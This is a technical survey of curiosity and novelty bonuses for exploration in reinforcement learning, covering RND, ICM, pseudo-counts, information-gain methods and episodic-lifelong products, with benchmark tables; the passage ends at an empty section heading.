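Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the predictor matches the target well on familiar images and badly on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error was lower when the predictor had trained on more images of that digit, as a novelty measure should be.

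RND avoids predicting the future, which helps when the screen shows something random, such as a coin toss. A forward model must predict the result before the coin lands, so its error never fades. RND computes its bonus after the coin has landed. Suppose the target's output is 0.3 for the picture of heads and 0.8 for the picture of tails. The predictor receives the picture as input, so it can learn both outputs, and the bonus falls to zero. Burda and colleagues also give the predictor enough capacity to represent the target, which removes errors caused by a model too simple for its task. The predictor can still make errors because it has seen too little data or because training hasn't found the best weights.

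A sufficiently good training method might copy the target perfectly, which would make the predictor correct even on images it wasn't trained on and the bonus vanish everywhere. The experiment with digits suggests that ordinary training doesn't do this. RND's bonus also lacks the fixed relation to the number of visits that a count bonus has. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in the bonus by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold when the states look alike.

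Burda and colleagues also relate RND's error to epistemic uncertainty by treating the outputs as members of an ensemble. But this uncertainty concerns a made-up task, predicting zero for every image, rather than how the world works. In practice, RND measures novelty. The householder who can't remember which switch works the porch light would get no bonus for trying them, because both switches and both lights are thoroughly familiar.

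### What the RND agent did

Burda and colleagues also had their agent estimate the future bonus and the future game score separately, so that the bonus return could continue into the next game while the game score return stopped at "game over". They argue that an agent whose future bonus dropped to zero at death would be too cautious, because a curious player who fails a tricky jump to a secret room loses little apart from the time needed to get back there. They did not carry the game score across games, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

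The two returns also have different discount factors. Raising the discount factor for game score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results. A reward 300 steps away is worth 5 per cent of its full value at 0.99 and 74 per cent at 0.999.

The agents trained on about 1.97 billion frames, just over a year of play at 60 frames a second. The environment used "sticky actions": 25 per cent of the time, the game repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of actions. Burda and colleagues compared RND with PPO alone, the learning algorithm it builds on, and with a "dynamics" bonus, which differed only in predicting the next image's random features from the current image and action.

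| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Dynamics bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

According to Burda and colleagues, this was the first time an agent had beaten the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without expert demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24, completed the first level and scored 17,500. Agents that received only the bonus, with no game score, still found more than half of the rooms. These scores are only roughly comparable with those from pseudo-counts, because Bellemare and colleagues' average of 3,439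 came from 100 million frames and RND used almost 20 times as many.

The agent with the dynamics bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step near a doorway would take the agent through, so the prediction error never went away, as in the noisy-TV problem.

Once the RND agent was collecting all the game rewards it could get reliably, it often kept returning to dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, though they didn't measure how often the agent took such risks. They suggest that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, which would keep the bonus for them high. Having separate returns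 for bonuses and game rewards may also contribute, because death doesn't end the bonus return and an agent that has already collected the rewards it knows about has little game score left to lose.

The agent was much worse at planning a whole level. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens any one door and then disappears. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving easier doors closed, although opening those doors would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, and the agent rarely found this strategy. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that the agent must coordinate over a long time.

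### The same agent for every bonus

By 2019, the best published score on Montezuma's Revenge was about 400,000, from Go-Explore, a method that returns to saved places instead of relying on a bonus. Researchers had set successive records using different learning algorithms, amounts of training and game settings, so it was unclear how much the bonuses had improved. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared the bonuses under the same conditions, and *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) extended the work. Bellemare, who had led the work on pseudo-counts, was a co-author.

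They trained one agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, on 200 million frames with sticky actions, and changed only the method of exploration. The bonuses were pseudo-counts from CTS, pseudo-counts from a stronger density model called PixelCNN, ICM and RND. For comparison, they ran plain ε-greedy exploration and noisy networks, which add adjustable random noise to the network's weights and give no bonus. As was usual in the field, they tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

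The bonuses helped on that game. RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy, though RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts. ICM did only slightly better than the methods without a bonus.

Bellemare and colleagues had listed six other games as hard to explore with sparse rewards. In these games, Taïga and colleagues saw no difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy did clearly better. Their scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, already show most of this.

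| Game | ε-greedy | CTS pseudo-count | ICM | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| Freeway | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 951 | 991 | 904 |
| Pitfall! | −4.0 | −13.9 | −13.1 | −3.6 | −4.5 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 12,156 | 320 | 96 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 1,921 | 2,076 | 2,347 | 2,064 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,435 | 1,220 |

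ICM's score on Private Eye is a large exception at this stage. Scores on Venture and Freeway depend heavily on the learning algorithm. On Venture, RND raised PPO's score from 0 to 1,859, but Rainbow reached 1,460 with ε-greedy alone. On Freeway, the pseudo-count bonus raised A3C's score from 0 to 27, but Rainbow reached 33 without it. Researchers had classed these games as hard because an early DQN agent could not play them well with ε-greedy exploration, but newer agents could.

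The CTS bonus lowered the score on four of five easy, standard games and raised it on the fifth, Seaquest. RND and ICM matched ε-greedy on these games but never beat it. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much, and the improvements weren't concentrated on the hard games. Methods that did better on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the suite. Only noisy networks gave a consistent improvement. An agent with noisy networks still maximises the game score, whereas a bonus changes what the agent maximises. On the tank game Robotank, for example, the agent with the CTS bonus scored 4.6 after 50 million frames, and the ε-greedy agent scored 62.2.

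Taïga and colleagues tested two defences of the bonuses. The first was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made them too strong for other games. They retuned CTS and RND on five easier games, but neither bonus did better on other easy games. The second was that curiosity needs more training to improve scores. They extended training to a billion frames, but on the hard games only RND on Montezuma's Revenge benefited. Other scores levelled off or fell, perhaps because the bonuses had faded to almost nothing. Taïga and colleagues concede that tuning for the longer training would probably have helped.

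They also suggest that a strong agent such as Rainbow might not need a bonus because it stores its experiences and replays the most informative ones more often. A rare event can therefore influence learning many times, even if no bonus sends the agent back to it.

### Limits of the critique, and later tests

The comparison's setup was less favourable to RND than to the other bonuses, because Taïga and colleagues used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical to their results. Taïga and colleagues reply that those techniques might help the other bonuses as well. But because the experiment didn't include them, it can't show that the complete RND system is no better than pseudo-counts. It does support Taïga and colleagues' central claim that much of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from something other than the bonus. The original papers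 also support this claim, since Bellemare and colleagues' score depended heavily on the learning algorithm and Burda and colleagues' score depended heavily on a discount factor.

Later results mostly agree. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) again found that different bonuses perform about equally well on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge. DreamerV2, the agent in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), has no explicit exploration method but roughly matched the score Taïga and colleagues had obtained with ICM on the same game.

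Other results are more favorable to bonuses. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) tested an uncertainty-based bonus on 57 Atari games. Lowering the bonus's weight, β, significantly raised the average score with little harm to scores on the hard games, so too large a β seems to cause at least some of the damage to easy games. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports better-than-human scores on all eight games in its hard-exploration set, using a single novelty bonus. That experiment didn't use sticky actions, so the games were more predictable than in Taïga and colleagues' tests.

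The ranking of bonuses also changes outside Atari. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), RND did best on Montezuma's Revenge, but an episodic bonus did best in Habitat, a photorealistic simulator of building interiors. Some researchers now take this variation into account when choosing tests. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately tests on both hard and easy Atari games, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell exactly why an agent does well or badly on them.

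Noise can make the bonuses perform differently on Montezuma's Revenge. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports that its count-based bonus began to outperform RND when the game was made to repeat actions more often. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that counts suit random environments better than prediction errors do, even though RND's target network is deterministic.

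## 2016 to 2026: random noise and the search for uncertainty that learning can reduce

### Agents with no task reward

In most of the Atari experiments, the agent's reward was the game score plus a bonus. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) removed the score and trained agents on curiosity alone. The study used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a version of Pong in which curious agents control both paddles, and two 3D mazes. The reward was a forward model's squared error, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM).

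They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because that signal can reveal the goal of the game. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns a point for every step it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. With the signal hidden, dying just returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they could already predict the start and so earned almost no bonus there.

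The agent with ICM's features collected more points than an agent acting at random on 75 per cent of the Atari games, and an agent with features from an untrained random network did so on 70 per cent. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In Breakout, hitting a brick makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent scored points as a by-product. In Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. In Super Mario Bros., the earlier ICM agent never finished the first level, but an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels.

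Random play is a weak baseline, and on a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents didn't beat it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to higher scores because game designers place new things along the route to winning. If so, the results may not carry over to environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

### A television in the maze

One of the mazes had nine rooms and a single reward, in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it. With a curiosity bonus added, they usually learned to reach it every time.

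Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

ICM's features ignored random static in the Doom maze, where the agent had no influence over it. In this maze, the agent has a remote control that changes the picture on the screen. A new picture shows that the agent has just pressed the button, so training an encoder to identify the agent's actions favors keeping the picture in its features.

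### Why prediction error cannot separate noise from ignorance

For a numerical forecast, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = variance of the outcome + (forecast − true average)²

Prediction error comes partly from aleatoric uncertainty, or random noise, and partly from the model's ignorance. A bonus for prediction error rewards the agent for the sum of the two.

Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads and an untried door a 50 per cent chance of opening, but the door always opens. If heads and an open door each count as 1, the model's squared error is 0.25 for both. The coin's error comes entirely from randomness, while the door's comes entirely from what the model hasn't yet learned. An agent rewarded for this error earns the same bonus for both, although it can learn something only from the door.

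A bonus for learning progress would separate them, but only after the agent had spent some time on the coin. Burda and colleagues add that the errors also persist without true randomness if the model is too simple or trains badly, or if the agent can't see something that affects the outcome.

### Five models, a coin and a door

An agent with several models can distinguish the coin's random outcome from the door's learnable one before it tries either. In this invented example, five models were trained on many coin tosses but on no attempts to open the door.

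| | Coin lands heads | Door opens |
|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Average forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error of the average forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty of the average forecast | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty of the separate forecasts | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Difference (epistemic uncertainty) | 0 bits | 0.26 bits |
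| Variance between the forecasts | 0 | 0.08 |

The 0.26 bits are also the information that the agent can expect to gain by trying the door. Suppose it starts out trusting each model equally, at 20 per cent. If the door opens, Bayes' rule shifts its trust towards the models that expected this, to 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such a shift:

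information gain = sum over the models of (new trust × log₂(new trust ÷ old trust))

The gain is 0.26 bits whether the door opens or stays shut. After a coin toss, the agent's trust in each model stays at 20 per cent because they all made the same forecast, so the gain is zero.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) derive the general version of this result in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If an ensemble represents the agent's beliefs, its disagreement equals the expected information gain.

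### Information gain and disagreement in neural networks

In 2016, Rein Houthooft and colleagues applied information gain to neural networks with Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME). Its world model is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. After each step, the program updates these distributions using the agent's latest observation. The bonus is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the update. Once the model has learned the odds of a coin toss, another toss barely changes the distributions, so the bonus is almost zero.

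Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* that updating the network for every step takes a great deal of computation. Caron and colleagues also note that the program can compute this bonus only after the agent has seen the outcome. The agent therefore can't use it to decide whether an untried door is worth a long walk.

In 2019, Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed a method that needs less computation, usually called Disagreement. They trained several forward models and used the variance between their predictions as the bonus, as in the last row of the table. When outcomes are random, the models all converge on the same average, so the bonus fades even though each model's error stays high. The program can also compute the variance before the agent acts.

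Plan2Explore, from 2020, uses this to plan. Its world model compresses images into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The program imagines sequences of actions inside the world model.
2. At each imagined step, an ensemble predicts the next internal description, and the agent earns a bonus for the ensemble's disagreement.
3. The agent improves its policy on these imagined sequences.
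4. It follows the policy in the real environment, and the new data improve the models.

The agent can therefore set out for a distant door because its models predict different things behind it. After the agent has explored, the designer can specify a task, and the agent learns a policy for that task inside the same world model.

### Surprise in a compressed description

Mazzaglia and colleagues designed Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS) to measure information gain without an ensemble or an update at every step. One network takes the current state and the action and predicts a distribution over a short list of hidden numbers. A second network also takes the next state and gives a revised distribution. A third reconstructs the next state from the hidden numbers. The bonus is the KL divergence between the revised distribution and the predicted one.

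This formula doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore noise. If the hidden numbers recorded whether a coin had landed heads, the revised distribution would differ from the prediction after every toss, and the agent would keep earning about one bit per toss indefinitely. Training discourages this by penalizing the difference between the two distributions. But it also rewards accurate reconstruction, which requires recording how the coin landed, so experiments are needed to find out whether LBS resists noise.

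Mazzaglia and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation of an underpowered car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many cells each agent visited when curiosity was its only reward. They then gave the agent a number to observe and a remote control that randomizes the number. In one version, the car freezes while the agent presses the remote. In the other, the car rolls on without power, so the agent has to choose between driving and watching the number.

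| Method | Cells visited, no noise | Noise, car freezes | Noise, car rolls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBS | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| VIME | 90% | 69% | 84% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 69% | 77% |
| ICM | 92% | 29% | 17% |
| RND | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| Random actions | 15% | 12% | 13% |

Without noise, ICM did as well as any method. With noise, it visited less than a third of the cells, while all three methods based on information gain still visited more than two thirds.

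RND also did badly. Its bonus can fade only as its predictor learns each new value of the random number, so an agent using RND can still be drawn to noise that keeps producing unfamiliar inputs. A second test, with images of handwritten digits, gave a similar result. A zero always led to a one, while a one led to a random digit from two to nine. After training, LBS and Disagreement gave about the same bonus for both transitions, but ICM and RND still gave more for the random transition.

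Three different ways of estimating information gain all worked in these experiments, which is good evidence that information gain helps with noise. The evidence that LBS is the best of the three is weaker, because its inventors ran the comparison and the problems were small.

### Why a bonus should fade to zero

Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that never fades can permanently draw the agent away from the best policy for its task. They therefore want a bonus that is large early in training and disappears once the agent has learned how its surroundings work.

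They prove that information gain does this in environments where the next state is a function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The main condition is that the agent's beliefs settle on the true function as data accumulate. The information gain then shrinks to zero, and each policy's value with the bonus approaches its value for the task alone. This guarantee does not extend to a bonus for prediction error.

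For one common type of model, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α a measure of how smooth the true function is. With α = 2 and two dimensions, the agent needs 8 times as much data to halve the bonus. With 20 dimensions it needs 4,096 times as much. So the guarantee may promise little within a realistic amount of training, although Caron and colleagues note that an agent that chooses its own data may be able to learn faster than this.

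The condition about beliefs can also fail. In Young's example of the two places, beliefs never settle if all the data come from the wrong place. The proof applies to exact Bayesian beliefs, which ensembles only approximate.

Caron and colleagues also show why rewarding a model's total uncertainty isn't enough. They fitted an ensemble to data that were plentiful but especially noisy in the middle of the range. Total uncertainty was highest in the middle, where there was little left to learn. Expected information gain stayed low there and rose where data were missing.

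### Penalizing noise

Information gain makes an agent indifferent to noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose a bonus that makes the agent avoid it:

bonus = expected information gain − λ × expected randomness of the next state

With the five models and λ = 0.5, the coin scores 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 bits and the door scores 0.26 − 0.5 × 0.74 = −0.11 bits, so the agent prefers the door. If the door always opens, its score rises to zero as the models learn this, while the coin's score stays at −0.5. Once the agent has learned everything it can, it will choose the most predictable actions. The idea comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which organisms act to reduce surprise in the long run.

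Furutanpey and Dustdar's working system, PRIME, only approximates this formula. They planned to measure information gain by how much several networks disagreed, but the networks trained towards shared targets and their disagreement fell to around one ten-millionth, the kind of collapse Young warned about. PRIME uses a count bonus instead, and subtracts a penalty based on how much the next state varies. It reduces or cancels the penalty if the next few steps are likely to lead somewhere informative.

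PRIME was tested on two small grids, without any task reward. On one, the agent can catch butterflies that move at random, and on the other it can find the exit of a maze.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |

PRIME did reasonably well on both grids, but so did RND, which has no penalty for noise. PRIME's counts also treat a position as new whenever the number of butterflies left has changed, so catching a butterfly makes the whole grid count as new. This explains much of why PRIME goes after butterflies.

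By the end of training, PRIME reached the maze exit only 4 per cent of the time, and the other curious agents' success rates fell too. Furutanpey and Dustdar had expected this, because once the bonus has faded, an agent with no task reward has no reason to go to the exit. They also acknowledge that avoiding noise can hurt an agent whose best action has an uncertain outcome.

### The alarm environment: inspect or play

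These tests measure exploration by scores and places visited. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) instead examines what an agent would find out if it followed the best possible policy for each bonus. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes.

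- **Inspect.** The display shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes dark for good.
- **Play.** The display stays on. It shows a digit that the agent controls with its buttons, and a colour that changes at random.

The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from playing with it. In both modes it can tell when the alarm rings.

Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if its records are enough to simulate the other's to any desired accuracy, whichever possible world is the real one. The simulation may use randomness but can't use any knowledge of which world is real. By this standard, inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected can copy what the alarm did and generate the display's output, because it knows the rule. An agent that played can't work out what the inspection would have shown.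 However long it has waited in silence, the alarm may still ring later or may never ring. The agent's records look the same in both cases, so any method of guessing must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If an agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error is (1 − s)/2.

### Which rewards lead to play

| Reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus, over any fixed period of 64 steps or more | Play |
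| Surprise (negative logarithm of the predicted probability), discounted | Play |
| "Square" reward for unlikely observations, discounted | Play |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Play |
| Information gain, discounted or over a fixed period | Inspect |
| Information gain, undiscounted and without end | Either |

The pseudo-count bonus favours play because the display keeps the observations varied. Over 100 steps, an agent that inspects sees the same blank observation almost every time and can earn a total bonus of no more than about 21, while an agent that plays can earn about 30 because its observations are spread over more types. The random colours keep producing surprise and Square rewards, however well the agent understands them. Earlier theoretical work had found that some knowledge-seeking agents are drawn to noise in this way. Empowerment rewards control over what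 happens next, and an agent that inspects gives up its control over the digit.

A reward for visiting all states evenly fails in a simpler environment. One action moves the agent to one of two states depending on a hidden fact, so taking it reveals the fact. Another action moves the agent to one of the same two states at random. The random action spreads the visits more evenly, so every optimal agent takes it and learns nothing.

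### Where information gain fails

Viteri and colleagues assume the agent initially believes that the alarm has a 1/2 chance of never ringing, a 1/4 chance of ringing at the first opportunity, a 1/8 chance of ringing at the second, and so on. This is two bits of uncertainty. An agent that inspects gains one bit immediately and the other as it waits. An agent that plays gains both bits by waiting, because each silent check makes a later alarm less likely. After ten silent checks, it gives a later alarm a probability of about one in a thousand. Both agents gain two bits in the end, so the agent has no reason to inspect if the bonus isn't discounted. With any discount factor below 1, inspecting is better because the information comes sooner.

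On average, under the agent's own beliefs, playing only delays the information. Viteri and colleagues still count this as a failure because they require the simulation to work in every possible world, including worlds where the alarm rings extremely late. Most reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards or train for a fixed period, so the tie seems less worrying in practice than the rewards that favour playing.

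Other measures of belief change can fail more clearly. In another example, the agent has to learn four independent bits. It can either see all four at once, or see three one at a time and never see the fourth.

| Reward, undiscounted | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (sum of squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
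| Absolute (sum of the sizes of the changes) | 1.88 | 3 |

All four rewards lead to inspection in the alarm environment if they are discounted. Here, however, the Hellinger and Absolute rewards give an agent more reward for learning less. The absolute change from a single observation cannot exceed 2, so an agent can collect more reward by spreading its learning over several steps. Information gain avoids this because the gains from each step always add up to the total reduction in uncertainty.

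### When the rewards do work

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier reward are reliable when the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent gives each a nonzero probability, and the rewards are undiscounted. Under these conditions, any policy that explores strictly better earns a strictly higher total reward. The proof also covers some infinite sets of worlds, but not the alarm's set, where an error can be tiny on average but large in some world.

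They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, where each error is how badly the agent's records simulate one of the experiments it could have carried out. A strictly better explorer always scores higher, but no algorithm can compute such a score accurately in every case. Some environments also make complete exploration impossible, whatever score is used. For instance, an agent may have to choose which of two hidden bits to read and never be able to read the other.

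The experimental support for this approach is limited. On 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version of the score led to lower simulation errors than the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. But Viteri and colleagues designed this presentation after seeing the cases, and an earlier benchmark, whose criteria they had fixed in advance, produced no wins over Brier. They say AI assistants contributed throughout the research, including to the proofs and experiments.

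Their results describe only optimal policies, and an agent in training may never find the policy that maximizes its bonus. It may also try inspecting many times before it settles on playing, so its training data can contain information that its final policy would never collect.

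## 2020 to 2026: multiplying novelty by uncertainty

An agent exploring a building has four options: a room it has never seen, a familiar lever whose effect it doesn't know, a new corridor that looks like all the others, and a screen that shows random pictures. The scores below are made up. The screen appears twice because its uncertainty depends on how the designer measures it.

| Option | Novelty | Uncertainty | Product | Sum |
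|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen room | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Familiar lever, effect unknown | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| New but predictable corridor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Random screen, scored by prediction error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| Random screen, scored by disagreement | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.95 |

If the designer rewards only uncertainty, measured by disagreement, the agent tries the lever first. Adding novelty and uncertainty gives the lever 60 per cent of the room's score, while multiplying them gives it only 14 per cent. Ranking the lever so low is a serious mistake if it opens the exit. When curiosity is the agent's only reward, the mistake only causes a delay, because exploring the room lowers both its novelty and its uncertainty. Once both fall to 0.25, the room's product is about 0.06 and the lever scores higher. But if there is also a task reward, the lever's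 small bonus may never outweigh it.

If the designer measures uncertainty by prediction error, the screen has the highest product and the highest sum in the table. If the designer uses disagreement instead, the screen has the lowest product, but its sum is still higher than the lever's because adding keeps the reward for its novelty. Multiplying can therefore protect an agent from noise only if the uncertainty term already ignores noise.

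### The products in use

The best-known product scores don't include an uncertainty term. RIDE (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, 2020) multiplies episodic novelty by impact, which is how much an action changes the features of the agent's observation:

bonus = size of the change in features ÷ √(visits to this state in the current episode)

If opening a door changes the features by 3, the agent earns a reward of 3 the first time and 1.5 on its fourth visit to the same state in that episode. The visit count keeps the agent from repeatedly opening and closing the same door. RIDE has no lifelong term, so opening the door earns 3 again in the next episode.

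Never Give Up, also from 2020, multiplies two kinds of novelty. Its episodic term compares the current observation with the most similar ones from the same episode. Its lifelong term comes from Random Network Distillation (RND), and the program clips it so that it stays between 1 and a fixed maximum:

bonus = episodic novelty × clipped lifelong novelty

When the lifelong factor is capped at 5, a place that is new to the agent's whole experience can earn up to five times the episodic bonus. The factor never drops below 1, so a thoroughly familiar place still earns the full episodic bonus. Agent57 uses the same kind of bonus and adds a controller that chooses among policies with different weights on curiosity and different discount factors. "Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" reports that the agent beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Because several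 parts of the agent had changed, that result is weak evidence about the effect of multiplying episodic and lifelong novelty.

NovelD (2021) rewards the agent for crossing from familiar places into unfamiliar ones:

bonus = (RND bonus of the next state − c × RND bonus of the current state) × first visit

The term in brackets counts as zero if it is negative, and "first visit" is 1 if the agent hasn't yet been in the next state this episode and 0 otherwise. Suppose c is 0.5, and the RND bonus is 0.2 for the current room and 0.8 for the next. The agent earns 0.7 for entering the next room and nothing for coming back, because 0.2 − 0.4 is negative. Entering the next room again in the same episode also earns nothing.

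The "first visit" rule only works if the program can tell that two observations show the same state. E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses, 2022) replaces the count with a calculation on features, which the program learns by guessing the agent's actions, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). If φ is the list of features of the current observation, and φᵢ are those of earlier observations in the episode, then

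bonus = φᵀ (sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ φ

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant chosen by the designer. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that the episode has not yet covered. For example, take λ = 1 and nine earlier observations that all had the features (1, 0). Another observation with (1, 0) earns 0.1, one with (0, 1) earns 1, and one with (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.68. E3B alone isn't a product, but researchers have used it as a factor in several.

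| Method | Episodic factor | Other factor | Includes uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | Visits this episode | Change in features | No |
| Never Give Up, Agent57 | Similarity to this episode's observations | Lifelong novelty (RND) | No |
| NovelD | First visit this episode | Increase in lifelong novelty (RND) | No |
| E3B × RND | E3B | Lifelong novelty (RND) | No |
| E3B × Plan2Explore | E3B | Ensemble disagreement | Yes |

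### Why designers multiplied two kinds of novelty

RIDE and NovelD were designed without a theory of when an agent needs each kind of novelty. In 2023, Mikael Henaff, Minqi Jiang and Roberta Raileanu looked for one in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*. They used MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games in which the map can change between episodes. In their MultiRoom task, the agent has to cross a row of rooms with walls of lava. It earns a reward only at the goal, and touching a wall ends the episode.

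The first experiments measured novelty by the agent's position on the map. The lifelong bonus was 1/√n, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 afterwards. With a single map, the agent with the lifelong bonus earned an average reward of 0.99. This fell to 0.59 with three maps, 0.23 with five, 0.02 with ten, and 0.00 when no map repeated. The agent with the episodic bonus earned between 0.78 and 0.98 across all these settings, including 0.87 when no map repeated.

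The lifelong bonus fails here because it treats the same position on different maps as one state. An agent that has often visited the top left corner on earlier maps no longer earns the bonus there, even if the goal is now in that corner.

The order reversed in a task called Corridors, where the map is always the same and most corridors are dead ends. The lifelong bonus led to an average reward of 0.96 and the episodic bonus to 0.10. For example, there might be ten corridors, with the goal at the end of one, and episodes just long enough to walk down a single corridor. The episodic bonus would be the same for all ten, so an agent that had settled on one would have no reason to try another, and a one in ten chance of having picked the right one. A lifelong bonus would shrink in the corridor the agent kept visiting, which would eventually make the others more attractive.

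Henaff and colleagues then multiplied the two bonuses. They also tried measuring novelty by the text messages the game displays, such as the one that appears when a door opens.

| Task | Novelty measured by | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, maps never repeat | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors, one map | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom, maps never repeat | Message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
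| MultiRoom, maps never repeat | Message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The product was the best of the three only in KeyRoom, where the agent must find a key and open a door, but it never did badly. In Corridors, every new step has an episodic novelty of 1, so the product equals the lifelong bonus. In MultiRoom, the agent starts in different places, which lowers the lifelong bonus about evenly across positions, so the ranking of places by the product is much the same as by the episodic bonus.

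The lifelong bonus worked in MultiRoom once it was based on messages, even though the maps still never repeated. A message about an opening door indicates progress on every map, while a position means something different on each. So the choice between episodic and lifelong novelty depends on the features as well as the environment. Henaff and colleagues argue that a lifelong bonus works when the features of valuable states stay the same from episode to episode, and fails when they change.

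### Multiplying compared with adding

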